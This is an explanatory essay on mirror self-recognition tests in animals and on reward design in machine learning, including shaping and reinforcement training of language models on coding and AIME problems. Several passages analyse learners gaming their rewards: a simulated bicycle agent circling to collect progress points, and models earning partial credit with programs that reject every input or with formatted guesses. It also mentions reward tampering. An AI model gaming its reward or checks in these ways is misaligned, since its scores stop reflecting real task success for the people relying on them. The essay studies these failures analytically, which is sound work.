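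The chimpanzees could not see or feel the marks directly and almost never touched them without a mirror, so they must have learned about the marks from the reflection. Because they reached for their own brows and not for the glass, Gallup inferred that they knew the reflection was theirs. He also made the stronger claim that they had a concept of self before they ever saw a mirror, and that the mirror was only "a means of mapping what the chimpanzee already knows".

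*Spontaneous expression of mirror self-recognition in monkeys* (Liu, Liu and Huang, 2017) points out that passing the mirror test can establish self-recognition, but failing can hardly rule it out. An animal may not care about marks, so later researchers also put one on the wrist, where the animal can see it directly. *Mirror self-recognition* (Anderson and Gallup, 2015) describes gorillas that were keenly interested in the wrist mark but ignored the one on the brow. Unfamiliarity with mirrors also matters. *The test used to see if animals are self-aware* (Popular Science) notes that children as old as six in some non-Western countries struggle with the test, probably not because they lack a sense of self.

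### A pigeon in a bib

Epstein, Lanza and Skinner gave three pigeons two separate courses of training over ten days. In the first, which used no mirror, the researchers stuck blue dots, one at a time, on parts of each pigeon's body that it could see, and shaped it to peck them for food. Pigeons do not ordinarily peck at themselves in this way. By the end, each bird would scan its body for a dot and peck it.

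In the second course, the dots were on the walls and floor of the box, which now had a mirror. The pigeon first earned food for pecking a dot that stayed in view, then for pecking the place where one had briefly flashed. Finally, the researchers flashed the dot only while the pigeon was facing the mirror, and the pigeon had to turn round and peck where the dot had been. No bird saw a dot on its own body while the mirror was available, and each spent a total of less than 15 hours with the mirror.

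For the test, the researchers stuck a dot on the pigeon's breast and put a white bib round its neck. The pigeon could just see the dot in the mirror, below the bib, when it stood upright, but the bib dropped over the dot when it lowered its head to look. No bird pecked at the dot during three minutes with the mirror covered. Within seconds after the researchers uncovered the mirror, each bird began to bob and peck towards the part of the bib that hid the dot. Observers scoring the videotapes counted 29 such responses from the three birds in three minutes. One bird also wore the bib without a dot, and it made no such pecks with the mirror covered or uncovered.

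Epstein and Koerner remark that this rate was more than ten times that of Gallup's chimpanzees. The comparison is weak evidence about recognition, because the pigeons had been trained to peck dots for food and were rewarded for only some of the pecks. Animals trained this way keep responding for a long time when no food comes.

The three researchers did not conclude that pigeons recognise themselves. In their paper, as quoted in the magazine Nautilus, they warned against attributing the result to a pigeon's "self-awareness". Epstein (1981), in *On Pigeons and People*, argued that the self-concept is a poor scientific category and had kept psychologists from looking for the experiences that produce the behaviour. He held that an animal passes the test once it has acquired two habits: touching marks on its body and using a mirror to locate things. Epstein and Koerner add that chimpanzees and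 children have both habits before they pass. They say the explanation would gain credibility if other animals that had learned both habits also passed, and lose it if a chimpanzee or child passed without one of them.

Attempts to repeat the pigeon result have had mixed success. Gelhard, Wohlman and Thompson reported a failure in 1982, but they had trouble with the training and gave up on one of their two birds after nearly a year. Testing whether the two habits combine requires a bird that has learned both. Carl Cheney succeeded with all four of his pigeons in 1984. *Sneaking a peek* (Ünver and colleagues, 2017) lists further failures by Thompson and Contie in 1986 and 1994. *Mirror-Induced Behavior in the Magpie* (Prior, Schwarz and Güntürkün, 2008) also cites a failed replication, in which pigeons directed less behaviour at their own bodies when a mirror was present.

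Uchino and Watanabe (2014), in *Self-recognition in pigeons revisited*, suggested that animals may fail the test because they lack one of the two habits, which would make the failure a false negative. According to *Investigating Behavioral Responses to Mirrors and the Mark Test* (2021), their pigeons earned food for pecking a mark in the box and then for pecking the same mark on their own bodies. A summary by the Behaviorist Book Club reports two birds and a positive result. The three successful studies used only nine pigeons in total, but they make it unlikely that the 1981 result was a fluke, although the training evidently does not work in every laboratory.

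### Monkeys that seemed to have both habits

Rhesus monkeys are a problem for the two-habit explanation, because two of them failed the mirror test even though they touched marks and could apparently use mirrors. Epstein and Koerner themselves describe the study, in which Gallup and two colleagues gave a rhesus mother and her infant more than 1,000 hours with a mirror and then marked both on the eyebrow and the belly. The mother touched the mark on her belly, and the infant repeatedly groomed the mark on its mother's eyebrow, but neither touched its own eyebrow. Macaques can also use mirrors to deal with objects. In 1928 a researcher described one that saw a person's threatening gesture in a mirror and turned round to face the person.

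Chang, Fang and colleagues in Shanghai proposed that monkeys lack a precise link between what they see in the mirror and what they feel of their own bodies. In *Mirror-Induced Self-Directed Behaviors in Rhesus Monkeys after Visual-Somatosensory Training* (2015), they tried to supply this link through touch. They seated seven rhesus monkeys in front of a mirror and aimed a laser at their faces that was strong enough to irritate the skin. A monkey could see the spot in the mirror while feeling it, and earned food for touching it.

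After two to five weeks, the monkeys also touched spots from a laser too weak to feel and marks made with odourless dye. When the researchers added a mark to a live video image of a monkey's face, the monkey touched the corresponding place on its real face. In their home cages, five of the seven monkeys touched marks and then looked at or smelled their fingers. These five also used the mirror to explore parts of their bodies they could not normally see. Four monkeys of similar age had got used to the mirror without laser training, and none of them passed a mark test or inspected itself.

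If the training made no difference, and five of these eleven monkeys were going to inspect themselves anyway, the probability that all five would be among the seven trained ones is C(7,5)/C(11,5) = 21/462, or about 4.5%. Chance is therefore a possible but unlikely explanation. The control group is a bigger weakness, because its monkeys missed every part of the training. Comparing the trained monkeys with others that had earned as much food for touching their faces, but with the mirror covered, would have shown whether the link between sight and touch mattered.

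In their next experiment, reported in *Spontaneous expression of mirror self-recognition in monkeys after learning precise visual-proprioceptive association*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) trained three monkeys to touch a laser spot on a board beside them rather than on their own bodies. The researchers held the monkeys' heads still in front of a mirror. The monkeys could see the spot only in the mirror, so they had to link its position there with the felt position of their own arm (proprioception). After several weeks, the researchers shone the spot on the monkeys' faces for the first time, and all three touched the right place. They also passed the standard mark test, both in the chair and in their home cages. In the cages, they used the mirror to explore unseen parts of their bodies, which untrained control monkeys did not do.

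*Neural Evidence of Mirror Self-Recognition in the Secondary Somatosensory Cortex of Macaque* (2021) reports a similar result from a laboratory in Japan. For two weeks, an experimenter gently touched a female Japanese macaque and moved her limbs while she sat in front of a full-length mirror. The monkey then touched laser spots on parts of her body that she could see only in the mirror, and spontaneously groomed such parts. The experimenters gave her food to keep her calm, but never as a reward for self-directed behaviour. The study had only one animal, and the experimenters continued training her until she appeared to recognise herself.

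### A missing link or a coached answer

The Shanghai group believes that it uncovered an ability. According to the Institute of Neuroscience's *Monkeys Spontaneously Show Mirror Self-Recognition after Learning Precise Instrumental Mirror Use*, animals may fail the test because they cannot link what they see in the mirror with what they feel, not because they lack awareness of their own bodies. Toda and Platt (2015), in *Animal Cognition*, welcomed the first study as closing a gap between monkeys and apes.

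Anderson and Gallup, writing before the second study appeared, called the result "a trained simulation of self-recognition". They compared it to teaching someone the answers to an intelligence test, which raises the score without making the person more intelligent. They hold that a valid mark must be unknown to the animal as well as unseen and unfelt. Gallup had made sure that his chimpanzees knew nothing of the marks before they saw the mirror, whereas Chang's monkeys had gone through thousands of trials of touching marks on their faces for food.

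Their argument about coaching can be put in terms of probabilities. The odds that an animal recognises itself, once it has passed, are

odds after = odds before × P(pass if it recognises itself) / P(pass if it does not)

Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that we are 10% confident that a monkey can recognise itself. Suppose also that without training, 60% of animals with this ability would pass the mirror test, compared with 2% of those without it. The ratio of these pass rates is 30, so a pass raises our confidence to about 77%. Now suppose that weeks of rewarded face-touching raise the pass rates to 95% and 90%. The ratio falls to about 1.06, and a pass raises our confidence only to about 10.5%. The monkey does the same thing in both cases, but a pass after training provides little evidence of self-recognition because most animals without the ability would also pass.

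An animal's failure on the mirror test without training is only moderate evidence that it lacks the ability. Using the same invented numbers, the failure lowers our confidence that the animal has the ability from 10% to about 4%, because four in ten animals with the ability would also fail.

Some of Anderson and Gallup's other objections are weaker. For example, they infer that the trained monkeys treated their own bodies as part of the environment, because the monkeys touched laser spots on the cage wall as readily as spots on themselves. But a monkey that has earned food for touching laser spots has a reason to touch them anywhere, whether or not it recognises itself. A more serious objection is that the dye in the videos looked fresh, so the monkeys might have seen or felt it without the mirror. This casts doubt on some of the mark tests, but not on what the monkeys did when unmarked.

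### What appeared without a reward

If training animals to pass a test spoils the test, researchers can look instead at behaviour that the training did not reward. In the 2017 experiment, this included touching the face, since the monkeys had practised only on a board. The pigeons had already done something very similar. They learned to use a mirror to find spots away from their bodies, and then succeeded when the spot was on the body. The monkeys generalised further from their training, because the pigeons had also learned to peck dots on themselves. Still, either animal could succeed with a rule such as "reach for the real place that matches the place in the mirror", which works as well for a breast or a face as for a wall. Anyone who credits the monkeys with self-recognition for touching the spot therefore has little reason to deny it to the pigeons.

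The researchers kept training the monkeys for about two weeks after the animals reached 100% accuracy. The psychologist Annika Paukner said in Popular Science that she suspected the monkeys had come to understand mirrors better without necessarily changing their sense of themselves.

Self-inspection in the home cage is better evidence, because a monkey with no spot to find has nothing to apply the rule to. Chang and colleagues reported that the monkeys in the first study explored parts of their bodies they could not normally see. Anderson and Gallup watched the videos and saw simple, stereotyped acts such as pulling at facial hair, nothing like the prolonged way a chimpanzee inspects the inside of its mouth. Monkeys often touch and scratch themselves anyway, so an observer has to check that the animal is looking in the mirror while it does so. In *Comparing the Performances of Chimpanzees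 (Pan troglodytes) and Gorillas* (2025), observers recorded 81 self-directed acts near a mirror or a control object, but the animal was looking at the object or mirror during only 27 of them. Two chimpanzees accounted for 26 of those 27, which suggests that rich self-inspection varies too much among chimpanzees to be a fair minimum standard for monkeys.

Self-inspection is also probably rewarded in some way. Epstein and Koerner suggest that it might develop in a chimpanzee when the animal happens to clean its teeth in front of a mirror, uses the image to guide its fingers, and dislodges more food than it would have without the mirror. The extra food rewards the behaviour without a trainer's involvement. A monkey that has learned to reach accurately with a mirror could discover the same benefits in its cage. Its self-inspection would then be learned, as it may be in chimpanzees, and the training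 would have given it the skill it needed to start.

Chimpanzees still need much less help. Some begin to recognise themselves within days of first seeing a mirror, while Gallup gave one macaque 2,400 hours with a mirror and other researchers gave macaques mirrors for as long as seven years, all without success. One group of untrained monkeys may be an exception. *Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta) Do Recognize Themselves in the Mirror* (Rajala, Reininger and colleagues, 2010) describes rhesus monkeys with surgical implants on their heads for brain recordings. The monkeys failed the mark test, yet two of them used a mirror to groom the skin around the implant for minutes at a time. Anderson and Gallup reject this evidence because a monkey can feel an implant. For that reason the grooming can't count as passing a mark test, but it fits the idea of a missing link between sight and touch, since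 an implant would let a monkey see and feel the same spot at once, as the irritating laser did.

The self-inspection after off-body training and the results from the monkeys with implants make it more likely than not that rhesus monkeys can learn to treat a reflection as a view of their own bodies. Rewarded face-touching alone does not explain the self-inspection. The evidence does not establish the concept of self that Gallup inferred from the chimpanzees' behaviour, and Anderson and Gallup suggested further tests. One is to remove the mirror for a while and then return it. Macaques that have stopped reacting socially to their reflections often start again when the mirror returns after a few days, or even when someone moves it to the other side of the cage, whereas chimpanzees have recognised themselves after a year without a mirror. Neither Shanghai procedure rewarded the monkeys for staying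 calm when a mirror returned, so renewed threats towards the reflection would be strong evidence against self-recognition.

Anderson and Gallup also proposed a task from the 1980s in which an animal has to find hidden food behind a barrier by watching its own hand in a mirror. Chimpanzees solved it easily, while rhesus monkeys threatened the hand as if it belonged to another monkey. Anderson and Gallup predicted that Chang's monkeys would find the task easy if they had really gained a sense of self. Success would have been informative for the seven monkeys in the first study, whose training was all on the face. But the three monkeys in the second study had spent weeks reaching for things they could see only in a mirror, so they could be expected to succeed whether or not they had gained a sense of self.

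## A simulated bicycle and programming problems learned through partial rewards

An animal trainer who sees a reward rule going wrong can change it immediately, but a researcher shaping a computer program's behaviour usually writes the rule as a formula before training starts. The program then learns whatever earns the most reward under that formula.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program, or agent, to keep a simulated bicycle upright and steer it to a target. According to *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* (2024), the target was 1,000 metres away and the agent used one network for balance and another for steering. It learned with Sarsa(λ), an algorithm that estimates how much reward will follow each action in each situation and corrects these estimates as rewards come in.

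Balancing is easier to reward than reaching a target. An untrained agent soon falls off, so every attempt produces feedback, and staying up slightly longer is a slight improvement. Randløv and Alstrøm averaged their balance results over 40 agents and counted 1,000 seconds without a fall as success. An agent that wobbles about at random will practically never reach a target a kilometre away, so they rewarded the agent for riding towards it.

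In their first experiments they did not penalise the agent for riding away, and it ended up circling its starting point at a distance of 20 to 50 metres. Klassen (2016) quotes their report of this as a warning in a set of lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

Circling can earn an agent more reward than riding to its target. Suppose the agent earns one point per metre of progress towards a target 1,000 metres away, loses no points for moving away, and later points count as much as early ones. A lap of radius r is 2πr metres long. Half of it brings the agent 2r metres closer, and the other half takes it back. Circling therefore earns about 32% as much per metre as riding straight. But the straight ride ends after 1,000 points, whereas the circling agent passes that total after about 3.1 kilometres and can carry on.

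*Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* reports that later algorithms learned the bicycle task with a single agent and no shaping. Whether a learner needs shaping therefore depends on its algorithm as well as the task.

### A bonus that cancels on the way back

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to reward progress without making circles profitable. The trainer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which should be higher for more promising states. For the bicycle, it could be minus the distance to the target. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives, on top of the ordinary reward, a bonus of

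F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which the agent multiplies a reward for each step of delay. If γ = 1, rewards keep their full value and the bonus equals the gain in potential. The agent then loses exactly as much by riding away from the target as it earned by riding towards it.

A small example, adapted from Klassen, has four places in a row, A, B, C and D, with a goal beyond D. Each step between neighbouring places loses the agent 1 point, and the last step, from D to the goal, earns 100. An agent that goes straight from A to the goal scores 97 points. To speed up learning, the trainer considers two bonuses. The naive one gives 3 points for each step forward between A and D. The other is F, with γ = 1 and potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for A, B, C and D, and 9 for the goal.

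| Reward | Straight to the goal | After n extra round trips between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward only | 97 | 97 − 2n |
| With the naive bonus | 106 | 106 + n |
| With F | 106 | 106 − 2n |

Under the naive bonus, the agent gains 2 points for stepping from A to B and loses 1 for stepping back. Each round trip gains 1 point, so the agent scores highest by never finishing. With F, the agent loses 4 points for stepping back, so a round trip loses 2 points, as it does under the ordinary reward.

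The same cancellation happens on any route in any task. Suppose the agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Its discounted bonuses over T steps add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))]

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) that comes from the second, and so on down the line. Only the two ends remain:

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks towards zero as T grows. If γ = 1, the trainer gives the final state a potential of zero, so the term disappears when the task ends. (In the example the goal has a potential of 9, which only adds the same 9 points to every ride that gets there.) Either way, the bonus changes the agent's total by −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent starts. Every policy's total shifts by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change.

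Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any bonus without this form makes a worse policy look best in some tasks. A trainer who uses such a bonus therefore needs to know more about the task.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem guarantees that a potential-based bonus doesn't change which policies are best, but a learner may still fail to find them. Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the bonus's benefit depends on the ordinary rewards and on the learner's initial estimates of what each action is worth. Suppose γ = 0.9 and every estimate starts at zero. A useful step that raises the potential from 10 to 11 earns a bonus of F = 0.9 × 11 − 10 = −0.1. The learner now rates this step below every action it hasn't tried, and may try those first.

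A potential can also contain most of the solution. Klassen notes that learning becomes easy if the potential of each state equals its true value, the total reward that the best policy would collect from there. The best action then has an expected reward of zero, including the bonus, and every worse action has a negative expected reward, so the agent can behave perfectly by looking one step ahead. The experiments in the 1999 paper used potentials that partly approximated this. On a grid where each attempted move succeeded 80% of the time, the potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which is roughly minus the number of moves still needed. On another grid, where the agent had to pick up numbered flags in order, the potential rose with each flag. Such a potential guides the agent along the route, so learning quickly with it is weak evidence that the agent would have found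 the route unaided.

A potential-based bonus may have no effect on a language model's training. GRPO, the algorithm that compares several answers to the same problem, usually gives each answer a single score at the end. All the answers start from the same state, so a bonus that adds up to −Φ(s₀) changes every score in the group equally. Each score's difference from the group average stays the same, and the model still learns nothing from a group of eight failures. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* make the general point that such a bonus leaves the advantage of one action over another unchanged. With this kind of scoring, partial credit can help only if some of it remains in the final score, and then the theorem no longer guarantees that the optimal policy stays the same.

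### Problems that the starting model never solved

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, used that unprotected kind of partial credit. Their partial reward for a programming problem is the share of tests the program passes. A perfect program gets the maximum of 1, as it would under a strict reward given only for passing every test. But the two rewards can rank imperfect models differently. A model whose programs always pass 90% of the tests averages 0.9 on the partial reward and 0 on the strict one. A model that writes a perfect program half the time, and otherwise writes one that passes no tests, averages 0.5 on both.

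Their main experiment adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots. Each robot carries a tape marked with a string of colours. One kind of machine removes the first colour and sends the robot along a path that depends on it, and another adds a colour to the end. Sun and colleagues replaced the game's drawings with a small programming language and wrote new puzzles, so that no model could have seen the solutions. In the family of puzzles they studied most, called HAS, the factory must accept a robot if its tape contains a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

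The starting model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a language model with about four billion parameters. It solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts at each. By the rule of three, those 12,800 failures put its average success rate below about 0.023%, or one in 4,300. GRPO with the strict reward did not improve it. Each training step used 768 answers, 16 for each of 48 problems, so a model that succeeded once in 100,000 attempts would write a correct program about once in 130 steps.

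Rewarding the share of tests passed improved the model at first, but progress levelled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test. The researchers then switched a model that had been through this warm-up to the strict reward. Its success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose abruptly, and the trained model eventually solved the whole test set.

Sun and colleagues call the jump "grokking", a term other researchers introduced for networks that memorise their training examples and start doing well on new ones only much later. Here the model was failing on its training problems too before the jump, so the two cases resemble each other mainly in the shape of the curve. A similar jump occurred with Nemotron-14B, a larger model from another developer, and with the Qwen model on two other sets of problems. On one of those sets, performance collapsed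 when training continued after the model had learned the task.

A success rate can rise suddenly without a sudden discovery, because small gains compound. Suppose the model begins the strict phase with a success rate of 0.01%, and each correct program makes later ones 10% more likely. At 768 attempts per step, the first success takes about 13 steps and the second about 12 more, and the waits keep getting shorter. The success rate takes about 140 steps to climb from 0.01% to 1%, but only another step or two to pass 50%. On a chart with a linear scale, the first 140 steps look flat, although the rate has risen a hundredfold.

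Real training is less regular than this, and Sun and colleagues believe the model discovered the key strategy at the moment of the jump. Comparing the first few correct programs with the later ones could test this. If the early programs already use the same strategy, the model had found it well before the curve turned upwards.

The researchers also tried to shorten the flat phase. In one version, they saved successful answers and added up to three of them to the group when the same problem came up again. In another, they also showed the model which tests its program had failed and let it continue writing. Both versions made the jump happen earlier, but saved answers slowed later learning, and feedback on failed tests made training less stable. The model often kept its original wrong solution even after seeing the failures.

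### How far the skill carried over

To test transfer, Sun and colleagues used a different kind of problem, in which the model writes a program that simulates balls bouncing inside polygons and predicts where a ball will be at a given time. They trained the Qwen model for 300 steps on basic versions of six kinds of scene, such as a rotating container or a ball under gravity. The model could already solve some of these, so they used the strict reward from the beginning. After a long flat phase, its success rate on the training problems jumped to about 70% around step 200.

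| Test problems | Solved after training |
|---|---|
| New problems at the training difficulty | 70–85% |
| Easy (one level harder than basic) | 50–75% |
| Medium | 15–50% |
| Hard | Under 10% |
| Features of two training scenes combined | 60–70% |
| Special set-ups that make the motion repeat exactly | Near zero |

The combined scenes are the most impressive result because the model had solved almost none of them before training. Sun and colleagues suggest that programs are easy to combine, since a model can join the code for a moving container to the code for gravity without a new idea. In their earlier tests on mathematics problems, transfer to combinations was much weaker.

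They think the model failed on repeating motion because it didn't invent a new kind of solution. But an accurate simulator shouldn't need one, since the laws of motion are the same and a ball that retraces its path is only a special case. The trained programs may be approximations that work for typical scenes, or the model may have had trouble with the format of these problems, which require positions at many evenly spaced times.

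None of these results measures how well a skill transfers when the starting model had no successes. The model that went from zero to full marks on HAS was tested on new patterns, but only from the same family of puzzles.

### Stuck on partial credit

When the reward is the share of tests passed, a program can earn reward even if it has nothing to do with the solution. In the HAS puzzles, the factory should reject any robot whose tape lacks the pattern. If half the tests involve such robots, a factory that rejects every robot scores 0.5 without examining the tape. Such factories are easy to write because the language rejects any robot that has no specified path.

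Suppose that seven of the eight programs in a group reject everyone and score 0.5. The eighth tries to follow the pattern but contains a mistake, and scores 0.4. GRPO divides by the spread of the scores, which is small here, so the eighth program gets a weight of about −2.65. The only correct answer in a group of eight would get a positive weight of the same size. Training then makes the more promising approach rarer, and once all eight programs reject everyone, the scores are identical and learning stops.

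Rewards for format carry a similar risk. Developers often add a small bonus when a model puts its final answer where the checker can find it. Suppose this bonus is 0.1 and a correct answer adds 1. On a very hard problem, a model that reasons at length runs out of space before answering in 20% of its attempts and finds the right answer in 0.5%, so its average reward is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.005 × 1 = 0.085. A model that immediately writes a correctly formatted guess averages 0.1 even if it is never right, so training on this reward favours guessing.

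These outcomes are milder than reward tampering, in which a model interferes with the scoring itself. Here the partial reward works as written, but the learner stops advancing once that reward no longer leads to the target, like the bicycle that kept collecting points for progress. The average reward may rise throughout, so anyone using partial credit needs to track complete successes separately.

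In the experiments on DELTA, Sun and colleagues' collection of problems, complete successes on HAS stayed below 0.01% while the model trained on the partial reward alone. Switching to the strict reward worked because this warm-up had made a few complete successes possible. On PREPEND, a harder family, the partial score rose modestly and levelled off, and the model never wrote a fully correct program. Switching to the strict reward at that point would have given GRPO no correct programs to reinforce.

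### Easier problems and head starts

A trainer can also keep the strict reward and change the problems. As an alternative to the warm-up, Sun and colleagues trained the Qwen model first on three basic families of factory puzzles, then on one of two intermediate families of about equal difficulty, and finally on HAS. In the REGEX family, the factory must recognise repeated patterns of colours. In the COMPR family, it must read the colours as binary digits and decide whether the number is large enough. The model mastered HAS almost completely after practising on REGEX, but never got far with it after practising on COMPR.

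Recognising a repeated pattern and finding a pattern inside a longer tape require similar programs, but comparing numbers requires a different kind. Prakash and Buvanesh likewise found that only some kinds of easier star-shaped graph helped with the large ones. A trainer could use something like a percentile schedule to decide how fast the problems should get harder, but would still have to find a family of problems that leads to the target. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a suitable family doesn't always exist, and regard it as an advantage of partial credit that it needs no extra problems.

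The trainer can also supply part of the solution. The learner in the earlier six-step example gets each step right with probability 0.1 and completes the whole sequence once in a million attempts. If the trainer supplies the first five steps, the learner finishes the sequence 10% of the time, and a reward for finishing is enough to strengthen the sixth step. Once the learner takes that step with probability 0.9, the trainer supplies only four, and the learner has a 9% chance of finishing. Working back to the beginning this way takes about 80 attempts in total to get the first success at each stage, the same as rewarding the steps in forward order. The trainer never rewards an unfinished sequence, so the learner cannot settle for one. But the trainer must already have a correct solution.

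Hints are less demanding. If a hint narrows the choice at each of six steps from ten equally likely options to two, the learner's chance of completing the sequence rises from one in a million to 0.5⁶, or one in 64, which is high enough for GRPO to use. The trainer then has to withdraw the hint gradually and test the learner without it, because a learner that succeeds only with the hint may have learned little more than how to follow instructions.

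All these aids provide information about the solution, which can be measured in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Choosing the right step from ten equally likely ones takes about 3.3 bits, so the six-step sequence takes about 20. Supplying five steps provides nearly 17 of those bits, and the hint that leaves two options per step provides about 14.

Rewards also supply information. A pass-or-fail score provides at most one bit, and far less when the result is almost certain. At a success rate of one in a million, it provides about 0.00002 bits per attempt on average, compared with about 0.44 bits at 9%, some 20,000 times as much. Partial credit and easier problems help largely by making the scores less predictable. The extra information is useful only if the score measures progress, since a score for neat formatting can be just as unpredictable.

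### What a first success shows about the starting model

Sun and colleagues present their HAS result as evidence that reward training can give a model a strategy it could not previously execute. They are disputing the view, held by other researchers, that such training only sharpens what the starting model can already do. The result shows that 128 failed attempts per problem do not prove that a skill is out of reach, but it is less clear that the starting model had no usable trace of the skill.

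The original test gave the starting model 12,800 attempts, far fewer than training did. The warm-up and the flat phase together lasted about 550 steps, or some 420,000 attempts, about 570 for each of the 742 training problems. A starting model that succeeded once in 100,000 attempts would very probably have scored zero on the original test, but would be expected to produce about four correct programs in 420,000 attempts. To show that training created the ability, researchers would have to sample the starting model at least that many times, preferably with a range of prompts and some worked examples in the new language.

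The unfamiliar language may also make the starting model look less able than it is. HAS puzzles closely resemble the standard computer science exercise of building a finite-state machine that reads a string one symbol at a time and tracks how much of a pattern it has seen. Sun and colleagues note the resemblance but argue that the game's limited set of parts requires unusual reasoning. One could ask the starting model to solve the same puzzles in Python. If it could, then the training mostly taught it to express a familiar method in an unfamiliar notation. If not, the case that it learned a new strategy would be much stronger.

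However, the partial rewards can't fully explain the success on HAS. The same model failed on PREPEND, a harder family of problems, with the same kind of reward, so it must have already had some ability on HAS that it lacked on PREPEND. I think both the rewards and that existing ability contributed.

The most likely explanation is that the model had already learned the parts of the method but almost never combined them in the new language, and that it learned to combine them because the partial reward made the first few complete programs possible.

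A failure after training needs to be interpreted with the same care. The model that practised on COMPR would have seemed unable to learn HAS, but the same starting model mastered it after practising on REGEX. Its failure on PREPEND may likewise reflect the choice of reward and problems. A developer can test this with modest computing resources, since Sun and colleagues needed about three days on 16 high-end processors for a run of 1,000 steps, but the developer must first think of each further route to the target.

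## Whether reward training gives reasoning models new abilities

Sun and colleagues dispute the view that reward training only sharpens what a model can already do. That view rests mainly on experiments by Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after reward training by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

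### The untrained model catches up

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues compared the base versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 billion) each with a version that other researchers had trained with GRPO. The test problems ranged from school arithmetic to the AIME, an American competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Both models in a pair got the same prompt, without worked examples, and the same sampling temperature.

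With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better. Two known for strong AIME results started nearly 30% ahead of their base models. But the base models' scores rose faster as the number of attempts, k, increased, and they overtook the trained models within tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva test set, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart at k = 128. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming problems and in mathematics problems with pictures.

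A hypothetical example shows how such a crossing can happen. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems in 5% of its attempts. Training raises the success rate to 60% on eight of them and lowers it to 0.01% on the other two. The average success rate for a single attempt rises from 5% to 48%, which makes the model far more useful to anyone who wants one good answer. With 128 attempts per problem, though, the base model solves practically all ten, while the trained model solves only about eight because it almost never solves the other two.

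Yue and colleagues also measured how probable the trained models' solutions were under the base models, and concluded that the base models could already have written them. Six training algorithms gave similar results, and with all six the trained model's score on one attempt was well below the base model's pass@256. Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, often did extend the range of problems a model could solve. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods, and suggest that longer training or interaction with an environment might change the result.

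### Right answers from wrong reasoning

When k is large, a model can score by luck. A program that picks at random from the AIME's 1,000 possible answers has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.999^1024) of giving the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. Models that give more varied answers benefit more from luck. A base model that varies its guesses may score on a problem where a trained model repeats one wrong answer 1,024 times, even if the base model has no better idea of the solution. In principle, then, a base model could overtake a trained one without being able to solve more problems.

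Yue and colleagues read solutions by hand to check whether correct answers came from sound reasoning or luck. For each model, they looked at school arithmetic problems that it solved at least once but in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model produced at least one soundly reasoned solution to 24 of its 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On the AIME, the base model had a sound solution to five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model to four of six. The programming results are also hard to explain by luck, because a program that passes every test is very unlikely to be a guess.

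In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed a stricter measure that counts an attempt as successful only if both the written reasoning and the answer are correct. On this measure, DAPO-Qwen-32B, a reward-trained version of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, outperformed the base model at every k up to 1,024. A smaller language model judged the reasoning, and the researchers confirmed its reliability with manual checks. However, base models often write untidy or badly formatted answers, and a judge that marks these down too readily would exaggerate the trained model's lead.

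Wen and colleagues also explain why a reward for the answer alone should improve the reasoning. Let c be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, a the chance that sound reasoning ends in the right answer, and b the chance that unsound reasoning does. In a large GRPO group, the average weights are

sound reasoning: (1 − c)(a − b)/σ

unsound reasoning: −c(a − b)/σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as a is larger than b, training favours sound reasoning on average. With c = 0.2, a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, the weights are about +1.46 and −0.36.

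Training gives a lucky correct answer the same reward as one reached by sound reasoning, a weakness the average does not show. In this example, 31% of the correct answers come from unsound reasoning, and training reinforces them too. The share is much higher on a very hard problem. If only one attempt in 10,000 uses sound reasoning and unsound reasoning reaches the right answer once in 1,000 attempts, more than nine in ten of the solutions that training reinforces are unsound.

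*Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (Deng, 2026) reports figures of this kind from an experiment. Deng trained Mathstral-7B, Mistral's mathematics model, with a variant of GRPO. Each training prompt included a smaller model's wrong solution to a different problem, which was meant to make Mathstral explore more widely. When tested without these drafts on the 2025 and 2026 AIME exams, the trained model beat the base model at every k up to 1,024. At k = 1,024, it scored 72.6% against 58.4% for 2025, and 71.7% against 62.7% for 2026. Each year has only 30 problems, so these leads are about four problems for 2025 and three for 2026.

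This appears to be a clear exception to the pattern that Yue and colleagues described. But Deng also had two language models grade the reasoning in 239 solutions with correct answers, without telling them which model had written each one. The solutions were for problems from the 2024 to 2026 papers that Deng's model solved and at least one comparison model did not, or the reverse. The graders found an error that undermined the argument in 231 of the 239 solutions (96.7%). Deng's model wrote 174 of the 239, including all eight that were valid or nearly so, and the comparison models wrote the other 65.

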